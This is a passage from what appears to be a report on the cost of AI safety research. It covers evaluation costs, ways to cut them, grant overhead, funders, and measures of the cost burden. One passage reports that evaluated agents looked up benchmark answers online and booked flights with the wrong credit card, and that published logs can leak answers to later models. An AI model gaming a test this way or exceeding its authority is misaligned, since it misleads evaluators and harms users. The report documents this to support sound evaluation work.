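| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below one would mean that prices rose, so the result for software repair, the only agent benchmark of the three, is compatible with no fall in prices. The estimate is based on 13 data points. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, whether or not it was a good buy, the factors dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

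Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a similar rate of decline in cost, about 5 to 10 times a year. For example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell roughly threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI warns that part of the decline may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than on real work.

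Falling prices help many safety researchers. Someone who studies how agents deceive their users, or who needs a competent model to grade answers, can often use a model that matches last year's best at a fraction of last year's price. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a test that costs $9,500 to run would cost between $950 and $1,900 a year later on a model of equal ability.

### Why testers of the newest models may not benefit

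A tester judging a new model before its release cannot substitute a cheaper one with the same score, because the new model's dangers may come from abilities that older models lack. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the price of reaching any given score fell. For example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many of them, the best score costs 10 times as much.

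The range from 3 to 18 is wide because few models have ever held the record, and Gundlach and colleagues' samples contain only five to seven per benchmark. They have firmer evidence that the average cost of a test has stayed the same or risen. Software-repair tests on some models cost thousands of dollars. They did not include the newer agent benchmarks, which are generally longer.

More recent prices are less discouraging. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the cost of running three recent models through the same agent software as of June 2026:

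| One pass through | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.5 | With Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 tasks) | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (517 software-repair tasks with images) | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |

On SWE-bench Verified this comes to between $1.43 and $1.87 a task, compared with the median of $3.26 that Ndzomga calculated for the leaderboard's 50-task version and the $32 a task that Claude Opus 4.1 cost at its high reasoning setting. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but it gives little reason to think that each new model costs more than the last to run on the same test.

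The total cost may still rise because testers are moving to longer tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* allows an agent up to 250 steps, compared with 100 in the original OSWorld, because its tasks take longer. An agent that used all 250 would reread about six times as much text as one that stopped at 100. A current price per completed task would help settle whether the total is rising, but no reliable figure exists yet. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, tried to estimate the trend in that price, but its data fit either a fall or a rise. Two-thirds of its observations combined prices with token counts from a later date.

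### Comparing the bill with human wages

An agent's cost can also be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete leave out what the agents cost. If task length and cost both triple each year, agents stay equally affordable compared with people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by Epoch AI, makes a similar point that even a high initial price has to be compared with the cost of having people solve the task.

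METR has started to make this comparison. It estimated that, in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is right, a company that wanted the improvement would save about $2,000 by using an agent that produced it for $500.

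A safety tester gets much less from that bargain. The company keeps the faster training code, while the tester wants to know whether the agent can write it and usually throws the code away. The tester also pays for every failed attempt and every repeat. Suppose an agent always costs a tenth as much as a person paid $150 an hour to do the same task. A test with 100 tasks that each take a person one hour, repeated eight times, costs $12,000. If each task takes a person 40 hours, the test costs $480,000, although the agent still costs a tenth as much as the person. Agents that can do longer tasks are more useful, but testing them costs more in the same proportion.

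In some tests, people cost more than computing power. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts to compare with the agents' attempts. If each expert attempt took the full eight hours, that is 568 hours, or about $85,000 at $150 an hour, far more than the GPU bill for one agent. Kapoor and colleagues write that before they built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. At the same wage, a 40-hour week costs $6,000, more than any single pass in Ndzomga's data. For a small lab that runs a modest test once, staff time may well be the larger expense.

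### Running fewer tasks

Testers can cut costs most easily by running fewer tasks. This works very well for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Researchers have cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%, and according to the Hugging Face article, another benchmark was made 100 to 200 times smaller and still ranked models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks already have far fewer tasks, and according to the article they can be made only 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

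Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The idea comes from educational testing theory. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, the information gained from the result is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help show which agent is better. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and saved a median of about $447 per agent across six of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

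The shorter tests ranked agents well. Ndzomga found an average rank correlation with the full test of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, and a lowest of 0.87. The shorter tests were much worse at predicting the actual scores. The best of several selection methods predicted 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest setting, but only 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents. Ndzomga's method also needs full-test results from at least five to ten agents, and it fails on SciCode, where only four tasks fall in the middle range.

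This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs the actual result, not the model's place in a ranking. The method also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent solved, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous new ability. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability and recommends a full run after a large jump in performance.

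Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used a stricter standard. Huang hid some of the tasks in old results and checked how often the remaining tasks correctly showed which of two agents had scored higher. The partial test could be wrong in at most 5% of cases, had to cover every group of tasks, and could leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps, met this standard with 15% of its tasks and TAU-bench with 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a different set of software-repair tasks, did not meet it even with 95%. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a ranking of many agents can look almost right while several agents with close scores are in the wrong order, and Huang counted those close cases. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 percentage points before calling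 one agent better, SWE-bench Lite met the standard with fewer tasks.

Budget caps have similar problems. Abbas and colleagues maintain inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 evaluations developed with the UK's AI Security Institute. Contributors who can't afford to check a new evaluation on the full data run a random part of it, up to $100 or 10% to 20% of the questions, and compare the score with the original result, which it should match within 5%. At $3.26 a task, $100 buys about 30 software-repair tasks. If the true score is 50%, the score on a random sample of 30 tasks will usually fall between 32% and 68%, so it cannot confirm a match that close. Confirming one would take nearly 400 tasks, costing about $1,250. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

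A tester can also simplify the tasks. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the agent writes the code for a replication but never runs it. This cuts the agent's cost from about $8,000 to $4,000 and the cost of grading each paper from $66 to $10, but the test no longer measures whether the code works.

### Stopping early and sharing results

Shi and colleagues leave the number of tasks alone and shorten the attempts. They trained two small prediction programs on records of earlier agents, one to recognize attempts that would succeed and one to recognize attempts that would fail. After every step, both programs estimate the outcome. When either is confident enough, the tester stops the agent and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, the savings depended on how much confidence the tester demanded:

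| Confidence required | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 85% | 52% | 68% | 2.9 points |
| 95% | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 97% | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

At the 95% setting, a $760 pass with GPT-5.5 would cost roughly $220 to $250 less. Savings on two other benchmarks were 13% to 25% of steps at similar levels of error. The programs did worse when the agent's scaffold was new to them, and they predicted success poorly outside SWE-bench Verified.

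The bigger problem for safety researchers is that stopping an attempt once the score seems clear leaves no record of what the agent would have done next, and that behavior may be the reason for running the test. Kapoor and colleagues learned from the full logs that agents had used the wrong credit card to book flights and had looked up answers online.

Sharing results does not reduce accuracy if the records are complete. Organizations often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, and Abbas and colleagues propose a database of trusted logs to prevent this duplication. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) built a similar database for *Messier*, with 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks and 745 agents. Most of the records came from public releases. New runs of five models on six benchmarks that had little public data cost about $10,000. The ability scores they calculated from the records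 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's separate index of model abilities.

Nobody has measured how much money such sharing saves. It helps most with models that others have already tested, so the first evaluator of a new model still pays the full price. A third-party evaluator may also have good reason to repeat a developer's test, since checking the developer's claim is part of the job. Publishing full logs can also spoil later tests if a model finds the answers in them, so anyone who publishes logs has to keep the answers out of reach of later models. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent got the correct answer online, either from the benchmark's own files or from a research paper.

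## Who pays: researchers, universities, funders, companies and taxpayers

The cost of computing power can fall on someone other than the person or institution that receives the bill. Public finance economists distinguish a tax's statutory incidence, which falls on the party legally required to pay it, from its economic incidence, which falls on the party that loses money because of it. If a government taxes employers for each worker, for instance, employers may pay lower wages, so workers bear part of the tax.

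### Who bears a higher price

Economists work out the split from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which the amount bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1%. For a small tax in a competitive market:

share borne by buyers = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

A tax on GPU rentals falls mostly on whichever side, buyers or sellers, is less able to change its plans. If a 1% change in price changes the amount supplied by 2% and the amount demanded by 0.5%, buyers bear 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%, of the tax, because sellers can put their machines to other uses while buyers mostly go on renting.

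A safety lab rents such a small part of the world's GPUs that its decisions don't affect the price. For the lab, the supply elasticity is practically infinite and the formula gives 100%, so a price rise like the one Nebius made in October falls entirely on the buyer's side. That side includes the researcher, the university, the funder and the people who would have used the results. The same principle suggests that a doctoral student with one grant, a thesis deadline and few alternatives will bear more of the increase than a foundation that can fund something else. No one has measured these shares for safety research, so the examples below illustrate the theory and do not estimate averages.

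The lab in the earlier example was renting eight H100s when Nebius raised its price by 17%. Under a fixed grant, the funder spends the same amount, Nebius receives the same amount for fewer hours, and the project loses computing time. The researcher can drop some experiments, move money from salaries, or work unpaid evenings to make the code more efficient. If the researcher drops experiments, part of the loss falls on others who would have used the results.

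If the funder tops up the grant by $3,744, the project goes ahead as planned. A donor who gives extra money covers the increase, but a foundation with a fixed annual budget has $3,744 less for other projects. The burden then falls on the applicant it turns down, who will probably never know that GPU prices contributed.

Who bears a price increase on donated computing depends on whether the company promised dollars or GPU-hours. Credits in dollars work like a fixed grant, so researchers get fewer hours when the price rises. If the company promised GPU-hours, it bears the increase, though its cost also depends on how busy its machines are. An hour on a GPU that would otherwise sit idle costs the company little more than electricity, while an hour that a customer would have rented costs it up to the full price in lost revenue. Companies therefore have the most reason to cut donations during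 a shortage, when researchers need them most.

### One $10,000 bill, four payers

Now suppose a researcher runs up a $10,000 bill with a company that sells access to its models through an API. What it costs depends on who holds the account:

| Payment | Cost to the payer | Who is likely to be worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own money | $10,000 after tax | The researcher |
| Federal grant at a university with 57% overhead | $15,700 | The project, if the grant is fixed; otherwise taxpayers or other applicants |
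| Small lab's general funds | $10,000 | The lab's other work, or its donors |
| Donated credits | Nothing | The company, usually by less than $10,000 |

Researchers who pay for computing themselves can't pass the cost on to anyone. At a tax rate of 25%, and with no way to deduct the expense, a researcher has to earn about $13,300 to pay a bill of about $10,000. Someone who lives on a personal grant is in a similar position, since computing and rent come out of the same money. The size of the burden depends on the researcher's income.

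A small lab's general funds, which donors haven't tied to a particular project, pay for things that grants often don't cover, such as the first months of work on an idea that no funder has agreed to support. The $10,000 would pay for about 67 hours of staff time at the $150 an hour used earlier, so losing it may mean that a pilot study never starts. A third-party evaluator can sometimes pass the cost on to the developer whose model it tests, but this makes the evaluator more dependent on that developer.

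Credits reduce the bill to zero, but they are rarely worth their face value to the researcher. Someone who would have spent $4,000 on the cheapest suitable model gains about $4,000 from $10,000 in credits for an expensive one, plus the value of any extra use. Both sides can still call this a $10,000 gift, though it also costs the company less than that if it has spare capacity, because its price includes a profit and a share of fixed costs.

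### Why a university grant pays more than the invoice

The extra $5,700 in the university case is overhead, which US grant rules call indirect costs or facilities and administrative costs. It reimburses the university for expenses that many projects share, such as buildings, electricity and accounting staff. Each university negotiates a percentage with the federal government and applies it to a base called modified total direct costs.

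The US federal grant rules, eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), include salaries, supplies, services and travel in this base and exclude equipment, rental costs and tuition support. Equipment means an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or the university's own accounting threshold if that is lower. A computer that costs less than the threshold counts as a supply.

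Federal rules exempt a large purchased machine from overhead and apply overhead to services, but the definition of which costs carry overhead doesn't mention cloud computing or APIs. Universities have generally not read its exclusion of rental costs as covering rented GPUs, though it might seem to. COGR's *Considerations around Cloud Computing* (2020), a presentation by an association of research universities, treats overhead on cloud spending as an open problem, and a 2015 COGR presentation described commercial cloud fees as direct costs subject to overhead.

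The 57% rate comes from the University of Washington's *UW waives indirect cost on cloud services*, an announcement from about 2015. It gave the example of a $100,000 cluster, which cost a grant $100,000, and $100,000 of Amazon or Microsoft cloud services, which cost it $157,000. Rates vary between universities and Washington's may have changed, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller purchases:

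| Purchase, with 57% overhead and a $10,000 equipment threshold | Charge to the grant |
|---|---|
| $10,000 of API use, treated as a service | $15,700 |
| $10,000 of API use, with overhead waived | $10,000 |
| $10,000 workstation, treated as equipment | $10,000 |
| $9,000 workstation, treated as a supply | $14,130 |

After overhead, the workstation with the lower list price costs the grant $4,130 more than the higher-priced one. Overhead can also favor buying over renting. At a 57% overhead rate, a cloud service has to be priced about 36% below a purchased machine that is exempt from overhead to cost the grant the same amount.

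Who bears the overhead depends on the grant. If the funder fixes the total, overhead comes out of the research money, and at a 57% rate a researcher with $10,000 left can buy only about $6,370 of tokens. If the funder sets an amount for research and adds overhead on top, taxpayers pay the extra $5,700 on $10,000 of tokens, or the agency funds fewer projects. Overhead can also affect small labs that work with a university, because it applies to the first $50,000 of each subaward (money the university passes to another organization to do part of the research). A $200,000 subaward to a safety lab adds $28,500 to the grant's cost, before any overhead the lab charges.

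Purchased machines have shared costs too. The University of Washington pointed out that someone has to house, power, cool and back up a cluster, while the only real overhead on a cloud service is paying an invoice. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. Running it at that power all year would cost about $8,800 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. The university usually pays this bill instead of the researcher, partly from overhead on other people's grants, so a biologist's grant may pay for some of the electricity behind an AI experiment.

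### Universities that waive overhead on cloud services

According to COGR, Washington's decision was the first known waiver of its kind, and some NSF programs restricted overhead on cloud spending between 2018 and 2020. UC San Diego's *Cloud Services* describes an exemption that began in July 2017. The university explained that overhead had encouraged researchers to buy enough equipment for their busiest periods and then use only a fraction of it. UNC Research's *Change in F&A Recovery on Cloud Computing Costs* (2022) announced that the University of North Carolina would stop collecting overhead on cloud software and cloud infrastructure from January 2023. The university cited limits that several funders had set and waivers at other universities.

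These policies do not clearly cover the bill in the example. UC San Diego lists its own computing services and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not the companies that sell access to their own models. Many of the same models are available through the three big cloud companies, so a researcher might pay no overhead on a model bought through Amazon and full overhead on the same model bought from its developer. Researchers can ask their grants office how it classifies each seller before choosing one. At 57%, overhead on a $10,000 bill would be $5,700, which could exceed any difference in token prices.

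A university that waives overhead on cloud spending still has to cover its shared costs. The overhead rate is the university's shared research costs divided by the spending in the base, so a university with $57 million in shared costs and a base of $100 million has a rate of 57%. If it removes $5 million of cloud spending from the base and its shared costs stay the same, it needs a rate of 60% (57 ÷ 95) to recover them. The next rate agreement could then shift the cost to every other project. If the university leaves the spending in the calculation but doesn't collect the overhead, it bears the loss itself. COGR listed the effect on rate agreements and the risk of perverse incentives among the issues for universities to consider. Under Washington's argument, the loss is small because cloud spending creates very little overhead.

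### What grant rules allow researchers to buy

Grants can generally pay for computing power, but some grant funds cannot cover payment in advance. UW–Madison's *Using Research Grant Funding for Cloud Services* allows researchers to charge Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services to grants through the university's contracts, as long as they follow federal and university rules. At the University of Iowa, Zumbach and McGuire's *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models* (2025) tells researchers that subscriptions and bulk token purchases count as prepayments, which two categories of grant funds cannot cover, and recommends paying for tokens as they are used.

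Zumbach and McGuire acknowledge that buying in bulk may save money, so under this rule researchers on those grants lose a possible discount. That loss is less harmful than it may seem, because the price of a given level of model performance has been falling several-fold a year, and a researcher who bought a large block of tokens in advance could end up tied to an outdated model. The rule matters more for small subscriptions, because if a grant can't pay for a student's chatbot or coding assistant, the department or the student has to.

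GPU rental is different. Prices rose during 2026, and a lab that had prepaid in January for a year's use would have avoided the increase. The Iowa memo covers only language models, but a university that applied its reasoning to GPU contracts would leave its researchers exposed to price rises that a company could avoid by signing early.

The Trump administration proposed limiting overhead on research grants to 15%, which would cut the total charge for the $10,000 bill to $11,500. Congress blocked the limit in its fiscal year 2026 spending bills, according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* (2026), from NAICU, an association of private colleges. A lower rate would make tokens cheaper for a grant but leave the university less money for the buildings, power and staff that its own cluster needs. Researchers who rely on campus machines could lose more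 than they gained.

In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a broad revision of the federal grant rules that would let agencies cancel grants they no longer consider in the national interest. The proposal would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). Congress barred OMB from finalizing it through 11 December 2026, as The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. But the NSF, which funds much academic computing research, has proposed similar rules, according to a letter from more than 100 organizations reported in Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

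Easier grant cancellation would make long GPU contracts riskier. If an agency canceled a grant halfway through the one-year, $190,600 contract described earlier, about $95,300 would still be due. The university would have to pay it unless the final settlement covered it. A cautious university might therefore refuse to sign, and its researchers would keep paying the higher on-demand price.

### The foundations behind safety grants

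Independent researchers and small labs depend more on private foundations. The following totals are one compiler's estimates from mid-2026, many of them best guesses from public information. They cover all AI safety grants, including those for policy work and training programs as well as computing power. The average grant is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | 2025 total | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected 2026 total |
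|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Not known | Not known | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $393,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Not known | Not known | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
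| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | None | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | None | None | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | None | None | None | $4 million |

The totals are about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. They probably count some money twice, because some of these organizations fund others or make grants through them. Several of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. The estimate for Longview, for example, doubles the growth that its website showed for the first half of the year.

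Even with these caveats, funding seems to have grown much faster than the price of computing power. If total funding tripled while H100 rental prices rose by about half, funders as a group could pay the higher prices and still support more research. This is strong evidence that rising prices have not made safety research as a whole unaffordable.

The new money doesn't reach everyone equally, though. Coefficient Giving and Longview account for about three-quarters of the expected total for 2026. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, although it also accepts applications. Manifund, an open platform where individual grantmakers can quickly fund small projects, expects to give the same amount as in 2025. Its average grant of about $26,000 is almost exactly the October price of renting eight H100s from Nebius for 30 days, so a researcher who rented them would have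 nothing left to live on. Adding the $3,744 from the earlier example to every 2025 grant would cost Manifund about $876,000, as much as 34 average grants. The real cost would be much lower, because most of its grants don't pay for a month of eight GPUs.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. At Nebius's October price, the smallest grant would cover less than six days on the eight-GPU machine. The largest would cover the one-year contract and leave about $9,400. The fund gives roughly $3 million a year. It is reorganizing, so payments may be late. Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact began making grants in 2026 and may help small applicants, but together they expect to give $24 million, little more than 1% of the total.

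The OpenAI Foundation, the source of the expected $250 million, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. If a researcher spends one of its grants on OpenAI's API, some of the money returns to the company as revenue. The grant is still useful to the researcher, but it costs OpenAI's shareholders less than the same grant spent on a competitor's model.

### Shared computing schemes and who can use them

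Governments, universities and charities also provide computing power directly, either free or below the market price. Who bears the cost therefore depends on who funds these schemes and who qualifies for them.

American taxpayers pay for much of the NAIRR, which is still a pilot, and companies have also contributed resources. The program serves researchers and educators in the United States, but a safety researcher in London or an independent researcher with no institution usually needs another source of computing power. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities make up most users of national computing systems, so the public money largely benefits people whose universities already have more equipment than others.

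India's government runs a shared computing facility under its IndiaAI Mission, where researchers, universities, students and startups can rent GPUs at subsidized rates, according to the business newspaper Mint. Universities told the newspaper in 2026 that they needed more predictable access for long projects. Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, said that academia's share of the GPU use and subsidies "has been very small" and suggested that every project funded by India's national research foundation should come with a set number of GPU-hours. His university would benefit from that change, and the article gives no usage figures to check his complaint against. But universities' own plans suggest that the facility doesn't meet all their needs. RV University is looking into sharing machines with its neighbors, and Cochin University of Science and Technology has opened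 a cluster of 24 A100s to other institutions for a fee.

Kakani's proposal differs from a subsidized price, which can benefit GPU owners instead of buyers. The incidence formula also applies to subsidies. If the number of available GPUs is fixed in the short run, the supply elasticity is zero and so is the buyers' share of the benefit. Buyers offer more for the same machines, the price rises, and the owners receive the subsidy. A government can prevent this by fixing the price in its contracts or paying for additional machines. Even then, someone has to decide who gets the subsidized hours, and startups that run GPUs all day can use far more of them than a university group. Attaching a set number of hours to each research grant would protect academics from that competition, provided that the government actually reserved the machines.

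Indian universities are also buying their own equipment. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur plans a 2-billion-rupee computing facility and has included it in a fundraising campaign, so donors will probably pay for it. At the prices Mint reported for India, 2.55 million to 5 million rupees per H100, the full sum would buy between 400 and 780 H100s. The facility will have fewer because some of the money has to pay for other hardware and the building.

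In early October 2026, The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on GPUs (*Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity*, 2026). Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs Harvard's Kempner Institute, a center for research on natural and artificial intelligence, said the new cluster would be about the size of the institute's own, which has 1,144 GPUs. The amount was not final, and a university spokesperson declined to comment on it.

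At that size, the purchase would cost about $22,000 per GPU. Renting 1,144 H100s for a year would cost about $27 million at October's index price of $2.74 an hour, so the cluster could pay for itself in less than a year if researchers kept it busy. This estimate leaves out electricity and staff, and Harvard has not said which chips it would buy. The comparison still helps explain why a university with $25 million might buy machines, while a small lab with $25,000 has to rent.

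The money would come from a $50 million fund that also supports neuroscience, immunology and energy research. If half of it goes to computing, researchers in those fields will bear part of the cost, though some of them would also use the new GPUs. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Priscilla Chan pay for the Kempner Institute's own cluster through a gift to Harvard of $500 million for the institute over 15 years. About $150 million of that is for computing, including engineers' salaries, according to a Yale report that The Harvard Crimson cited.

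Access to the two clusters would also differ. The institute gives priority to its own affiliates, and its standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Sabatini said the new GPUs would be available to the whole university. Safety researchers in any Harvard department could therefore use them, but the announced plans do not include access for researchers elsewhere.

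The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offers outside safety researchers free time on a GPU cluster. Its donors pay, and researchers qualify based on their subject rather than their employer. This makes it a better fit for small safety groups than a university cluster, but it lasts only as long as donors support it. Researchers would need to confirm that the cluster is accepting new projects before planning an experiment around it.

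## Measuring the burden as a share of income or budget

A $10,000 bill for computing power may be a minor expense for a university group with several grants, but it is three months' income for a doctoral student on $40,000 a year. The usual way to compare them is to divide the cost by what the payer has:

budget share = price × quantity ÷ income or budget

If the lab that rented eight H100s from Nebius for 30 days had a yearly budget of $100,000, the rental would have cost $22,176, or 22% of the budget, before the October price rise and $25,920, or 26%, after it. But if the lab had only $22,176 to spend and switched the machine off early, its share would have stayed at 22% even though it got 14% fewer GPU-hours. For small price changes, the budget share rises only if buyers cut their use by less than 1% for each 1% increase in price. Anyone who compares budget shares over time therefore also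 needs to know how much computing the money bought.

### Regressive, proportional and progressive burdens

A cost is regressive if it takes a larger share of smaller budgets, proportional if it takes the same share of every budget, and progressive if it takes a larger share of larger budgets. A cost that is the same for everyone is regressive, because doubling the budget halves the share. When labs choose how much to spend on computing, the burden depends on how quickly spending rises with the budget. If labs with 10% more money spend 5% more on computing, the burden is regressive, and if they spend 20% more, it is progressive.

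Both patterns probably occur in safety research. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks costs about the same for every tester who runs the same model, so it takes the largest share of the smallest budgets. Larger customers can also get lower prices through long contracts. But a lab that trains its own models can use almost any amount of computing power, and its computing costs may grow faster than its budget.

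The same hardware takes up a larger share of research spending at some universities than at others. Allen and Taufer calculated yearly spending on computing research at 146 of the most research-intensive US universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for EPSCoR, an NSF program for states that have received little NSF funding, and $14.9 million elsewhere. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of how academics can train models on the hardware they have, reports that a machine with eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2024. That is 4.1% of the median in EPSCoR states and 1.7% of the median elsewhere.

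The gap can widen even when everyone faces the same price. Allen and Taufer cite a yearly survey of US computing departments that grant doctorates, in which research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. If budgets moved that way again while the price of computing rose by 50%, and departments bought the same amount of computing as before, its share of the budget would fall by about 6% at the 90th percentile and rise by about 50% at the 10th and 25th.

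### Measures from health care, broadband and heating

Governments and international organizations already measure whether people can afford necessities, and their methods could be adapted to computing power.

Health economists call a household's medical spending catastrophic when it exceeds a set share of the household's resources. The UN's development goals have used thresholds of 10% and 25% of total household spending or income. Economists count the households above the threshold and often calculate how far above it they are. A similar measure for AI safety research could be the number of people whose computing bills exceed 10% of their income or 25% of their grant. These thresholds would be arbitrary, but publishing results for several would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

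Under another version of the health measure, spending is catastrophic if it exceeds 40% of what a household has left after subtracting what it needs for food and other basics. This version suits independent researchers who live on their grants. A researcher with a $50,000 grant and $40,000 in living costs has $10,000 left for research. A $4,000 computing bill is 8% of the grant but 40% of the remaining money.

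In 2018 the UN Broadband Commission set a target for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2% of monthly national income per person by 2025. This measure uses the price of a standard package, so it needs no data on what people bought. A package for safety research might contain 100 hours on an H100 and one agent's run through the seven benchmarks in Ndzomga's data. At October's median advertised rate, the GPU time would cost $353, and the median benchmark runs would cost about $800. The total of roughly $1,150 is 35% of one month's pay for a student on $40,000 a year. Statisticians could update this figure every month from published prices, but they would have to agree on a package, and any single package would be wrong for some researchers, such as theorists, who need none of it, or evaluators of long agent tasks, who need far more.

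Fuel poverty is the closest parallel. For years the British government counted a household as fuel-poor if it would have to spend more than 10% of its income to keep its home adequately warm. The calculation used the cost of the heating the home needed, not what the family spent, so a family that underheated its home to save money still counted. The equivalent for a researcher is the cost of running the planned study properly, divided by the available budget, whether or not the study took place. However, homes have a recommended temperature, while researchers disagree about how many tasks, models and repeats a study needs.

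A budget share is also a poor measure of what the payer has left. A researcher who spends $15,000 of a $60,000 grant on compute and a lab that spends $500,000 of $2 million both spend 25%, but the researcher has $45,000 left to live on and the lab can still pay several people. Housing researchers deal with this by comparing the income left after rent with the cost of other necessities. England's current fuel-poverty measure similarly counts households in energy-inefficient homes whose income would fall below the poverty line after housing and energy costs. For a lab, the natural equivalent is the number of months of salaries it can still pay after paying for compute.

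### Which income or budget to divide by

The choice of denominator can change the measured burden more than any plausible change in GPU prices. Here is a $10,000 compute bill as a share of five denominators. The amounts are illustrative, except for the grant, which is Manifund's average for 2025.

| Denominator | Amount | Share taken by a $10,000 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of a postdoctoral researcher | $70,000 | 14% |
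| Doctoral stipend | $40,000 | 25% |
| One small grant | $26,000 | 38% |
| Small lab's yearly budget | $3 million | 0.3% |
| The same lab's unrestricted funds | $150,000 | 7% |

The right denominator is the income or budget that pays for the computing. Personal income and stipends are relevant only when researchers pay for computing themselves. If a student runs experiments on a university cluster, dividing the market value of that computing by the stipend gives a large number, even though the student pays nothing. A single grant is the right denominator for a project whose funder won't add money, and it's the easiest to document because the grant agreement states the amount.

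Measuring a small lab's computing costs against its yearly budget usually understates the burden, because funders may have tied most of that budget to other projects. Unrestricted funds are a better denominator for pilot studies and unexpected costs, while the full budget suits a lab that plans its computing a year ahead and includes it in every grant application. The same bill can therefore be 0.3% of a lab's full budget or 7% of its unrestricted funds, and the appropriate figure depends on whether the lab planned for the cost.

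The cost and the funding also have to cover the same period. A $40,000 cost is 20% of a $200,000 grant, but if the grant is spread evenly over two years and the whole cost falls in the first, it is 40% of that year's money. If the $200,000 also has to cover overhead at 57%, a $10,000 API bill uses 7.9% of the grant, although the invoice alone is 5%.

### A $40,000 evaluation and three grants

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller grant and can exceed the whole grant. Kapoor and colleagues ran an agent evaluation for about $40,000, which is 20% of the Long-Term Future Fund's largest grant ($200,000), 80% of a $50,000 grant, and eight times the fund's smallest grant ($5,000).

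In practice, the three grant holders wouldn't all run the same study. Suppose the one with $200,000 pays the full price, the one with $50,000 tests the model on an eighth of the tasks for $5,000, and the one with $5,000 receives $40,000 in credits from the company whose model is being tested.

| Grant | Cost of the full study ÷ grant | Cash spent ÷ grant | Cash and credits ÷ (grant + credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
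| $200,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 800% | 0% | 89% |

Counting only cash reverses the ranking, so the researcher with the most money appears to bear the heaviest burden and the one with the least appears to bear none. Adding the credits to both compute spending and budget gives the smallest grant holder the highest share again, at 89%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researcher couldn't have spent the credits on anything but compute.

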